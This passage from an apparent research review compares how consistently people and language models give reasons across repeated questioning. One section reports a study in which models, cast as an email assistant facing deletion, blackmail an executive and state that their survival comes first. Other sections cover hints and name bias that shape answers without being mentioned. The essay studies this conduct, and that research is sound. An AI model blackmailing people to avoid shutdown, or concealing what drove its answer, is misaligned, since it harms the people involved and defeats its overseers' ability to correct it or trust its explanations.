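The same process makes reasons much less stable than choices. Suppose a voter has ten considerations, seven for Yes and three for No, and thinks of three at random and follows the majority. This voter favours Yes about 82% of the time and takes the same side on two occasions about 70% of the time, but the chance of thinking of the same three considerations both times is only 1 in 120. Real voters repeat their reasons far more often than that, because some considerations come to mind much more easily than others. Still, the example shows how somebody can have a fairly settled view and give different reasons for it each time, without forgetting or inventing anything.

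This theory has good evidence about people's answers but weaker evidence about their reasons. Zaller and Feldman asked people what came to mind when they thought about a question, some just before they answered it and others just after. The comments made afterwards correlated with the answers at about 0.70, and those made beforehand at about 0.40. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of the gap to coding errors. But people who justify an answer they have just given would also produce such a gap, so the higher correlation isn't proof that the considerations came first.

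Recent events also influenced the Irish voters' reasons less than earlier experiments would suggest. Those experiments found that recent prompts can have large effects on people's answers. In one, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. Pope Francis visited Ireland two days before Murphy and colleagues sent out their three-month survey, and the visit set off a public debate about the church. Yet the share of Yes voters who gave an anti-church reason rose only from 7% to 9%, then fell back to 7%. Perhaps a news story affects answers less than a question asked a minute earlier.

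### Whether people draw on a shared pool

Koriat (2012), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, gives a more exact version of this idea that also covers how confident people feel. Someone choosing between a supermarket and a marketplace might recall their last shopping trip, picture the stalls and notice that the day is hot. In Koriat's model, the person calls up at most seven such thoughts or images, each favouring one option, and stops early if three in a row agree. The more the thoughts and images agree, the more confident the person feels.

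Suppose 70% of the available thoughts favour the supermarket, and the person draws all seven. The chance that six or seven of them favour it is

7 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3 + 0.7⁷ = 0.329.

The chance that six or seven favour the marketplace is 0.004. People who choose the marketplace on a given day therefore usually do so by a narrow margin, and they should feel less sure.

Koriat asked 41 students to make 60 everyday choices, such as dog or cat, each five times over two days a week apart. When someone chose one option four times and the other once, their confidence averaged 69 out of 100 for the usual choice and 41 for the exception. Students were also a little more confident when they agreed with most of the others (82 against 77). Koriat takes this as a sign that people draw their thoughts from a largely shared pool.

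Koriat's data show that the pool is not entirely common for preferences. If it were, asking one person again would be no different from asking someone new. The average majority in his study was roughly 70%, and on a question that splits people 70 to 30, two strangers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the students repeated their own first choice 97% of the time. Koriat accepts that personal tastes are partly individual, and he found that confidence was much more closely tied to a student's own consistency than to agreement with others.

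These figures are for choices. The voters' reasons resembled those of strangers much more than the students' preferences did. That would make sense if people have their own tastes but explain them with arguments that everybody knows. The Irish media had covered the arguments for legal abortion for months, so any Yes voter could use them, whereas only a few could mention a personal reason such as a cousin's illness. The comparison is loose, though, because the students picked one of two options within a week and the voters wrote freely over a year.

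### How giving reasons can change the attitude

Asking people for their reasons can also change the attitude they are explaining. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had 43 students look at five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, mostly cats with captions. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their college and major. Every student could then take a poster home without being watched.

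Of the students who had written about other things, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had explained their feelings about the posters. When the researchers phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with the poster they had chosen.

According to Wilson and colleagues, people often can't say exactly why they like a painting, so they mention what is easy to put into words. Students found it easy to say something nice about the cats, and they gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them. In their account, the students then adopted the attitude that their reasons implied and chose accordingly. Over the following weeks, the reasons faded, the students' usual taste returned, and some regretted choosing a cat poster.

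The random assignment makes it fairly clear that giving reasons changed the choices. The rest of the explanation is less certain, as Wilson and colleagues admit. The study was small, and nobody measured the students' tastes before they gave reasons. The effect also seemed to occur mainly among students who had taken few art courses. Explaining beliefs may have little effect on people whose beliefs are settled and consistent, which could include many of the Irish voters.

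The result means that in a retest, the first interview may interfere with what the second one measures. A person asked why they like their job might mention the salary because it is easy to say, and briefly come to value the job for its salary. If that wears off before the second interview, the person will give different reasons. The first answer will then have been the unusual one, even though researchers normally judge the second answer against it.

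### How an earlier answer makes later ones match

The first interview can also make people look more consistent than they otherwise would. They may remember what they said and repeat it, whether or not they remember their motives. A reason they have recently put into words may come to mind more easily next time, as Zaller and Feldman's third assumption implies. And if stating a reason changes their attitude, they will still hold the new attitude at a second interview soon afterwards.

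Koriat's students seemed to partly remember their earlier answers. They took an average of 4.0 seconds to choose in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 2.6 a week later. But repetition can't fully explain their consistency, because the choices they later repeated were already the ones they made with most confidence in the first round.

The evidence on reasons is thinner. *Poor memory for intentions* (2011), a blog post about the CD study, reports that repeatedly asking people to recall their intentions introduces a consistency that may be bogus. This matters in police work because investigators tend to treat consistent recall as a sign of accuracy, but a suspect who has explained himself several times may be consistent because he has practised his explanation.

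The Irish voters changed their reasons less after the first three months, with about 1.3 changes between later surveys compared with 1.6 between the first two. Practice could explain this, but so could the greater length of the first answers, since people who write more have more to leave out the next time.

Practice may also have offset some forgetting, which could explain why consistency did not fall with delay. By the twelve-month survey, every voter in the analysis had already answered the same question three times, and each time was a chance to rehearse the answer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some voters to skip the surveys at three and six months, then comparing the two groups at twelve. If the voters who skipped those surveys matched their first answers less closely, repeated surveying would account for part of the consistency.

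## How a language model's reasons vary between samples

A person who answers the same question twice may have forgotten something, changed their mind or rehearsed between answers. None of this can happen to a language model between resamples, so any difference in its reasons must arise as the model generates them.

### Where the variation enters

At temperatures above 0, the obvious source of variation is the random draw of each token. Most draws make little difference, but some change everything that follows. A model explaining why it turned down a loan application might be almost equally likely to begin with "Income" or "Debt", and the next few sentences will probably be about whichever subject it begins with.

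*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for such turning points in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers took a finished answer and had the model write new endings from each token in turn. In some answers, a single token abruptly raised the model's confidence in its final answer from low to high.

An experimenter can repeat the same random draws by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, or avoid random draws by setting the temperature to 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the output can still change because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch a request lands in can affect the arithmetic.

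Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changes, a chip may add the same numbers in a different order and so round them differently. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The same batch always gives the same output, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

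The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of the changed software took 42 seconds instead of 26, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it.

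Batching prompts together rarely changes which token a model picks, and only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. The leading token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. But one change can redirect the rest of a reply, and at 0.19% per token, a 300-token explanation has about a 43% chance of containing at least one. In a separate test on maths problems, 53.8% of a small model's solutions differed somewhere between the single and batched runs.

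*ReasonBENCH* compared how much benchmark scores varied over repeated runs at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, for nine combinations of reasoning strategy and task. If random draws were the main cause of the variation, scores should have varied much less at 0. They varied about as much as at 0.7, and in several combinations more. Having models reason for longer didn't make their scores steadier either. Some of the strategies make random choices of their own, so the server may not have caused all the variation at temperature 0. These results are for scores, and a model can change its reasons while keeping the same score.

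Temperature can still have a large effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, had small models act as clinical agents, which look up patient records and order tests or drugs. On the researchers' own equipment, always taking the top token gave the same output every time. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 21 tasks, and in 11 of them the orders differed across five runs of the same task. At 0.7, it placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed in all 43.

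### When the answer changes and the reasons follow

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave models legal disputes from US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. In one dispute, about a restriction on commercial speech, all three main models changed their verdicts between runs. Such a restriction is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. The models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it and that it didn't when they struck it down.

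In this study the models had to think step by step before choosing a winner, so differences in how they weighed the arguments may have produced the different verdicts, rather than being made up afterwards to justify them.

Difficult law explains only part of the instability. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 disputes, and about 11.5 would be expected if instability in one model were unrelated to instability in the others. A dispute that is close for one model is often fairly clear for another. Temperature explains little of the difference between models here. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that always runs at temperature 1, changed its verdict in 14 of 50 disputes (28%), while GPT-4o did so in 43% of disputes at temperature 0. These models are old and 50 disputes is a small sample, but the comparison fits the *ReasonBENCH* result.

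### When the answer holds and the reasons change

On medical exam questions, language models often repeat an answer but give different reasons for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 such questions, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Each reply had to contain the model's reasoning, three to five key clinical factors and a single answer. Depending on the model, 73% to 96% of runs on a question gave the same answer. But the overlap between the key factors in two runs, measured as shared factors divided by all factors named, averaged only 0.03 to 0.14. Two lists of five that share one factor have an overlap of 0.11, so many pairs of runs must have shared no factors.

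These figures seem too low. If the researchers compared the factors word for word, "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defects" would count as different reasons. The overlap between two different models averaged 0.088, slightly more than the average of about 0.07 between runs of the same model. A model is unlikely to give reasons closer to another model's than to its own, so much of the apparent change is probably in wording. The written reasoning appears much more consistent, with average embedding similarities from 0.66 to 0.89, but these may be too high because every run describes the same patient.

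Shergadwala's word counts are clearer evidence that reasons can change while the verdict stays the same, because 185 and 192 cannot be paraphrases of each other.

Whether an answer counts as consistent also depends on how much of it researchers record. Bellibatlu and colleagues found 43 tasks in which Llama's orders varied between runs at the higher temperature. In 22 of them, the benchmark had marked all five runs as failures, so someone who saw only the marks would have judged the model consistent. In 28 of the 43, the orders differed in a medical code, a dose or the substance to be tested, rather than only in format.

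### When only the wording changes

The two versions of Feynman's birthplace are compatible because Queens is part of New York City, and they differ only in detail. The eight DeepSeek runs in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* give a broader measure of this kind of variation. The table compares the similarity between those runs with the similarity between four different models, leaving out two yes-or-no questions.

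| Type of question | Number of questions | Similarity between DeepSeek's runs | Similarity between different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 1 | 0.921 | 0.959 |
| Descriptive | 23 | 0.750 | 0.666 |
| Evaluative | 5 | 0.586 | 0.459 |
| Explanatory | 13 | 0.551 | 0.474 |

The study attributes most of the variation on factual and descriptive questions to wording. This is plausible, because the paper DeepSeek was reading contains the answers to questions such as which data the researchers used. However, the factual score is based on a single question.

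The results for explanatory questions, which ask why the researchers did something, are harder to interpret. Their average of 0.551 could mean that DeepSeek gave different reasons or that it gave the same reasons in different words, and embeddings can't distinguish between the two. The drop from descriptive to explanatory questions was almost the same between different models (0.192) as between DeepSeek's own runs (0.199), so it probably has more to do with the questions than with DeepSeek.

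The lowest score, 0.355, was for a question about why something was missing or unused. Papers often contain little about what their authors decided not to do. A model that has to explain such a decision has little text to rely on, and may make up a different reason each time. Large variation can therefore be a warning that the source doesn't contain the answer.

### Regenerating an explanation from the middle

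Comparing finished explanations doesn't show whether the parts that vary influenced the decision. To test this, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) went back to a chosen sentence in a model's reasoning and had the model continue from that point 100 times. If the sentence matters, the final decisions should shift when the model writes something different there.

In the main test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair. Its reasoning may include lines that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

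Macar and colleagues collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Replacing a sentence once was not enough, since a model can make the same point again later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, and then compared the outcomes using a measure called KL divergence:

D = the sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here q is an outcome's share of the runs with the original sentence, and p is its share of the runs without the idea. D is 0 if the shares are the same. For statements about self-preservation, D was about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and the model blackmailed Kyle in half the runs with the statement, a D of 0.003 would mean that removing the idea changed the blackmail rate by about 4 percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

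The statements about survival therefore look more like rationalisations than causes. But self-preservation could still be a motive, because the emails announcing the wipe remained in the prompt and a model could react to them without writing about survival. Macar and colleagues don't treat the result as definitive either.

The method also casts some doubt on experiments in which researchers rewrite a model's reasoning by hand, like the one with the star that had supposedly gained hydrogen. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or suggesting alternatives into the blackmail reasoning. Of the handwritten sentences, 24.5% had no effect on the nearby text, compared with 11.4% of the sentences the model had generated at the same point. If a handwritten edit doesn't change the answer, the model may only have ignored a sentence that was out of place.

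### Why one explanation can mislead

In another test, Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They chose eight prompts on which its decision varied, and on average it said yes in 46.3% of runs. At that rate, two runs on the same résumé disagree about half the time. An applicant who received one explanation might learn that they were overqualified, but not that nearly half the runs would have invited them to an interview.

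The explanation would be partly right, because sentences calling a candidate overqualified did make the model more likely to answer no. Other influences were harder to spot. Sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often made a yes less likely, although someone who read one in a single explanation would probably take it as a compliment.

Some biases become visible only across hundreds of samples. In one study, models assessed the same résumés under names typical of different ethnic groups and genders, which models almost never mention as a reason. Black female names changed how often particular sentences appeared in the responses, compared with white male names. On average, these changes could account for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, though the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

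Hints work in a similar way. Telling a model that a professor favours a certain wrong answer usually doesn't change its reply, but when it does, the model may not mention the professor. Macar and colleagues picked 40 questions on which such a hint swayed a DeepSeek model and chose, for each, one piece of reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it. The model reached the professor's answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30% less often, a difference that nobody could notice by reading one explanation.

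### What steady reasons would show

If a model gives the same reason in nearly every run, one sample is a good guide to the reason it will give next time, but not evidence that the reason is true. For example, Thinking Machines Lab made a model's 1,000 replies to a prompt about Richard Feynman identical by changing how the server did its arithmetic, which gave the model no new information about Feynman or itself.

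Models can also be consistently wrong. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, five times each at temperature 0. Among replies that had to include an explanation, the passage reduced the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. The consistency of the final answers fell only from 0.878 to 0.869, where 1 means the same answer in all five runs. The five models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent while getting more problems wrong.

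Bolla and colleagues argue that consistency can be a bad sign. They removed each key factor from the medical question and checked whether the model's answer changed, which it did for only 23.3% of the factors. Answers changed less often on questions that a model answered consistently, with a correlation of −0.466. Part of that correlation is an artefact, because the score also counts changes that would have happened without the removal, and these are more common when a model is inconsistent. For example, a model that splits 70 to 30 between two answers will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs even with nothing removed.

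A model's reasons can also be consistent because they are generic. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated models' explanations by stage of moral development. It compared them across six moral dilemmas, not across repeated runs of the same dilemma. The average stage was 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food and 5.61 for one about a runaway trolley, whereas people tend to shift between stages from one dilemma to another. The study concludes that the models were not adapting to the problem. This is slightly overstated, because two explanations at the same stage can cite different considerations.

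*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) compared the structure of models' diagnostic reasoning across patients. Even accurate models reasoned no more similarly about clinically similar cases than about dissimilar ones. If a model cites chest pain in all ten runs on one patient, a researcher should also check what it cites for a patient without chest pain.

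## Is resampling a model like re-asking one person or polling many?

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times whether someone should report a colleague for padding their expenses. Seven of the answers are yes, usually out of fairness to the rest of the staff, and three are no, usually out of loyalty. If the runs are like ten interviews with one person, that person is inconsistent and their reasons are hard to take seriously. But the split needs no explanation if the runs are like interviews with ten different people, because people disagree about such things.

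We can tell which description is right only by comparing how much the ten answers differ with how much one person's answers differ over time and how much answers differ from person to person.

### Lasting differences and passing ones

A person's answer to a survey question has three parts:

answer = everyone's average + this person's usual distance from it + today's departure from this person's usual answer

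Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out answers are. If lasting differences between people are unrelated to the noise that changes from one occasion to the next, the variances of the two add up. Suppose the total variance of people's answers is 1 and lasting differences account for 0.7 of it. Noise accounts for the other 0.3, and the question has a reliability of 0.7. Asking one person repeatedly would show a variance of about 0.3, while asking many people once each would show the full 1, because people's usual views also differ.

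If resampling a model is like re-asking one person, the model's run-to-run variance should be about as large as the noise in one person's answers. If it is like polling many people, the variance should be about as large as the total variance in their answers, which includes both that noise and the lasting differences between people. The two predictions are the same only when people have no lasting differences, as would happen if everyone drew on a single shared pool of thoughts.

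### Fourteen thousand people and their synthetic copies

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured these quantities with the European Social Survey. They turned 500 respondents from each of 28 countries into personas, which are descriptions that a model is told to answer as. Each persona listed 31 attributes: country, nine facts such as age and health, and 21 values, such as how much being rich or following traditions mattered to the person. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 of the survey's attitude questions as each persona. The models returned only the option they chose, so the results concern answers and not reasons.

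The persona explained a variance of 0.192 in real people's answers, 0.617 in Gemini's and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini's, on a scale where the total variance of the people's answers is 1. The models relied heavily on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of what the persona predicted in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 25% of what it predicted in people's.

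The persona left 0.808 of the variance in people's answers unexplained, which is roughly what a pollster would find among people who all fit one description. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times as each of 1,000 personas to see whether resampling produces the same variety. The variance between runs averaged 0.098, or 12% of the unexplained variance in people's answers. Repeating a persona prompt is therefore a very poor substitute for interviewing several people who fit the persona.

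The 12% is less informative about the other reading because the 0.808 combines lasting differences between people who share a description with noise in each person's answer on the day. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't separate the two. Suchecki and Florès therefore tried a range of assumed reliabilities. The table splits the 0.808 similarly, assuming that a persona can't predict noise.

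| Assumed human reliability | One person's noise | Lasting differences that the persona misses | GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance as a share of one person's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.708 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.508 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.308 | 20% |

If people's answers have a reliability of 0.7, the model varies about a third as much as one person would. It would vary as much as a person only if that reliability were about 0.9, which is higher than for most attitude questions. GPT-5-mini gave exactly the same answer in 70.5% of pairs of runs. The Americans Zaller and Feldman describe did so about half the time, though they answered different questions and were asked six months apart.

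The average hides large differences between questions. Run-to-run variance was 0.035 for life satisfaction and 0.263 for whether the country needs loyalty towards its leaders. GPT-5-mini was very consistent on interest in politics, mainly because it picked "Quite interested" for 88.6% of personas. A fifth of the real people said they were not at all interested, but the two models chose that option only 0.1% of the time.

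Other results suggest that the model isn't behaving like a respondent at all. Its answers correlated at only 0.26 (0.28 for Gemini) with those of the people it was copying. They correlated at 0.55 (0.59 for Gemini) with the estimated average answer of people who fit the description, while the real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44. Someone asked to guess how a 47-year-old Polish woman with certain values would answer might produce the same pattern, so Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge working from a few cues. On that view, resampling is like asking a steady judge to repeat a guess about a type of person.

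### When every run gives the same answer

"Even Mike can bake a cake" implies that Mike is a poor cook, and "Only Mike can bake a cake" implies that he is a good one. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026), 108 people rated the ability of the person in such sentences from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B rated each sentence 20 times, with the rating scale laid out in four different ways. People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31, while Llama gave them a 5 in all 2,400 runs.

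These runs used a temperature of 1, which people often assume gives humanlike variety. For a subset of the sentences, Brousse and Radpour also tried temperatures from 0 to 2, and the ratings hardly changed. The formula for token probabilities explains how this can happen. If the score for "5" is 10 points above each of the other four ratings' scores, the model picks it 99.98% of the time at a temperature of 1 and still 97% at 2.

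Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs of one model is noise around a single fixed judgment, while variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. Their claim about models is too strong as a general rule. Macar and colleagues' small model split almost evenly on whether to interview job candidates, which is odd to call a fixed judgment. Another reason for doubt is that Llama's task came close to having a right answer.

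Suchecki and Florès report that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeatedly asked an older model, GPT-3.5, several nuanced social-science questions and found little or no variation in its answers. Park and colleagues called this a "correct answer" effect because the model responded as if each question had a correct answer, even though none did.

When a question has a correct answer, a simulated crowd can be more accurate than a real one, which would include people who don't know the answer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) tried to recreate studies in which many people guess at facts, such as how many bones an adult has, and the median guess is close to the truth. With the most advanced model in the study, most of the simulated participants answered all ten questions exactly right.

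### Models as samples of a population

The case for treating a model as a population comes from studies that change the prompt between runs. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave a model descriptions of survey respondents, and its answers reproduced patterns of opinion found in US surveys. The variety in such sets of answers, which researchers now call silicon samples, comes mostly from the descriptions, so this result is not evidence that repeating a single prompt is like polling many people.

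In later tests, which Suchecki and Florès review, silicon samples have matched groups better than individuals. C. Wang (2026) found that adding a country label to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the same simulation provided almost no information about individuals. Peng and colleagues (2026) built "digital twins" from detailed information about particular people. Over 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those people's answers was only about 0.2.

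Silicon samples also miss many combinations of opinions that real people hold. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one across a whole questionnaire. Under their main settings, all six models did worse than a crude method that picked each answer separately at random, in proportion to how many people gave it. In Suchecki and Florès's data, people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, and the models' answers along about five. A few answers therefore predict the rest better for a synthetic respondent than for a real person.

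A pollster who interviews 10,000 people instead of 100 gets a much more precise estimate of public opinion, but 10,000 synthetic answers give a very precise estimate only of what the model produces, which may be some way from public opinion. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a method for choosing how many synthetic answers to use, so that the margin of error is wide enough to allow for the model's mistakes. For yes-or-no questions, that number is the number of real people whose answers would be as informative as the model's.

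### Whether a second guess is worth a second person

Averaging guesses is another way to tell one respondent from many. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Averaging in another person's guess helps more, because it cancels lasting personal biases as well as noise.

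Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured the difference with 1.2 million guesses from a Dutch casino chain's promotions. Visitors estimated how many objects, such as fake pearls, were in a giant champagne glass, and many entered more than once. Let τ² be the variance of people's lasting biases and σ² the variance of the noise in each guess. Averaging endless guesses from one person removes the noise but leaves τ². Averaging single guesses from T people leaves (τ² + σ²) ÷ T. The two are equal when

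T = 1 + σ² ÷ τ²

In the casino data, T was between 1.46 and 1.57, so the average of any number of guesses from one person would be less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people. This implies that the variance of lasting biases was about twice that of the noise.

If resampling a model is like re-asking one person, averaging its answers should soon stop helping, and adding a different model should help more. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each make eight difficult estimates 30 times. One was Amazon's average share price in 2024, with the company's name withheld. Claude's median guess was $145, compared with the true figure of $184.63. Claude's typical single guess was 22.55% off, and so was the average of all 30, because every guess was too low.

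Brenne and Meske also pooled ten new runs from each model. On seven of the eight tasks, the pooled average was more accurate than the three models' own averages typically were. Polling different people brings a similar benefit, but the estimates of Google's share price varied less between models than between runs of the same model, the reverse of what van Dolder and van den Assem found in people. The models' 30-run averages were about $134, $138 and $140, while single runs of the same model had standard deviations from $12 to $33. The true figure was about $163. The pooled average came closer, at about $145, but averaging the three original figures gives under $138, so the rest of the improvement probably came from luck in the new runs.

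Forecasting research also finds that some models answer almost like a single respondent. Averaging forecasts helps only to the extent that they differ, since the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose one forecast gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09.

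In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a tournament. The best team took two forecasts from a model specially trained for the task and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that each could replace the other. With so few questions, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. Aitchison and colleagues note that models may reach the same probability through different reasoning, so two models with interchangeable forecasts could still give different reasons.

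Copies of one model don't act like a crowd even when they discuss a question. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small groups of models discuss questions ranging from visual estimates to sports forecasts. Discussion made groups of different models more accurate, as it does groups of people, but it didn't make groups of copies more accurate.

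### What remembering an answer does

Memory also affects how much a second guess is worth. Vul and Pashler found that averaging two guesses helped more when people made them three weeks apart. The casino guesses show why, since the correlation between a player's two guesses was more than 0.8 when the player entered them at the same time and about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. The players chose when to guess again, so other differences between players may explain part of this drop.

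If people can't remember their answers, re-asking one person can be equivalent to polling many. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment by Stroop in which people repeatedly ranked weights that looked identical. They couldn't recall their earlier rankings, and one person's repeated errors were as independent of each other as errors from different people. But forgetting probably wasn't enough on its own to make the errors independent. Few people also have a lasting slant about which of two lookalike weights is heavier, as many do about abortion.

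Like Stroop's participants, a resampled model can't recall its earlier answers. But its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, so any lasting bias affects every run. That is how Claude could make 30 separate guesses about Amazon that were all too low.

Researchers can give a model the equivalent of a memory by putting its earlier answer in the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked it for a final choice, usually after showing it advice attributed to a fictitious second model. The prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

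Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first answer, it switched only if the advice contradicted that answer. The 32.5% includes switches prompted by advice, so it isn't a plain resampling rate. But the comparison shows that seeing its earlier answer makes a model more consistent, much as memory seems to do for people.

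The same model can look steady or erratic depending on how a researcher repeats the question. A model asked for its reasons twice in one conversation can reread its first answer, while a resampled model has no access to it. To compare people with resampled models, it would be fairer to wait weeks before retesting the people, although they will still remember something.

### Which entity gives the answers

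Whether ten runs count as one respondent also depends on what counts as a respondent. The simplest candidate is the model itself. Every run uses the same parameters, so on this view all ten answers come from one respondent, and a seven-to-three split is a property of that respondent, just as a tendency to land heads is a property of a loaded coin.

Another candidate is the character the model presents, such as the helpful assistant companies train it to be, or a Polish woman described in a persona prompt. On this view, running the model twice with the same persona is re-asking one character, and running it with two different personas is asking two, even though the model is the same.

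In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot is playing a role, and that at any point in a conversation it is best thought of as many possible characters, all consistent with the text so far. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has picked an object without having done so. When it finally has to name the object, it produces one that fits its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the reply, it may produce a different one that also fits.

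This describes some unstable explanations well. A model that turns down a loan and then explains why may not have settled on a reason beforehand, and each resample may give a different reason that fits the decision. A model that writes hidden "thinking" could avoid this by recording a reason there at the start and keeping to it for as long as that text remains in the context.

One objection to the role-play account is that an actor normally has views of their own, separate from the character's. If there is no such actor behind the model's character, "playing a role" may add little to saying that the model tends to behave in a certain way. And if the same character appears in practically every run, it is simpler to attribute the behaviour to the model. Llama's 2,400 identical ratings fit that explanation better than the idea that the model could play many different characters. A defender could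 reply that the prompt allowed only one kind of answer, and that a vaguer prompt would produce more characters.

An experiment could help answer this by checking whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated within a run. If each run draws a different character, a model that calls most people trustworthy should also call them fair in the same run. If the variation is only noise, the answers should vary independently. Suchecki and Florès can't test this because they asked each question in a separate context. But if they had asked all the questions in one context, the model would have seen its earlier answers and might have stayed consistent with them, as Gemma did.

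### Repeating a prompt and varying it

The evidence suggests that resampling a model with the same prompt is more like re-asking one person than polling many, though this person has no memory of earlier interviews and, at least on attitude questions, is steadier than most. Disagreement between runs is therefore inconsistency in that model's answers. Reporting it as a spread of opinion would be a mistake, even when the split matches the public's.

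This affects how much ten runs can prove. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the case of a model that answers n test questions K times each:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + run-to-run variance ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each question more times reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question differently, not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. If the model's chance of getting a question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each question twice instead of once reduces the total variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Treating ten runs each of 100 questions, or of 100 personas, as 1,000 independent answers therefore makes a result look more certain than it is.

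Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation. A model that answers yes in 55% of runs at a temperature of 1 might do so every time at 0. It would then look like a person with a firm opinion, even though its scores for yes and no would be as close as before.

Polling is a better comparison when the prompts describe different people, though such a poll exaggerates how well a description of someone predicts their opinions. The best designs vary the persona and also repeat each prompt. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) has each model answer 30 questions as 100 personas, ten times each, which takes 30,000 requests per model. The spread of the ten repeats measures run-to-run variation, and the differences between the personas' averages measure the effect of the persona.

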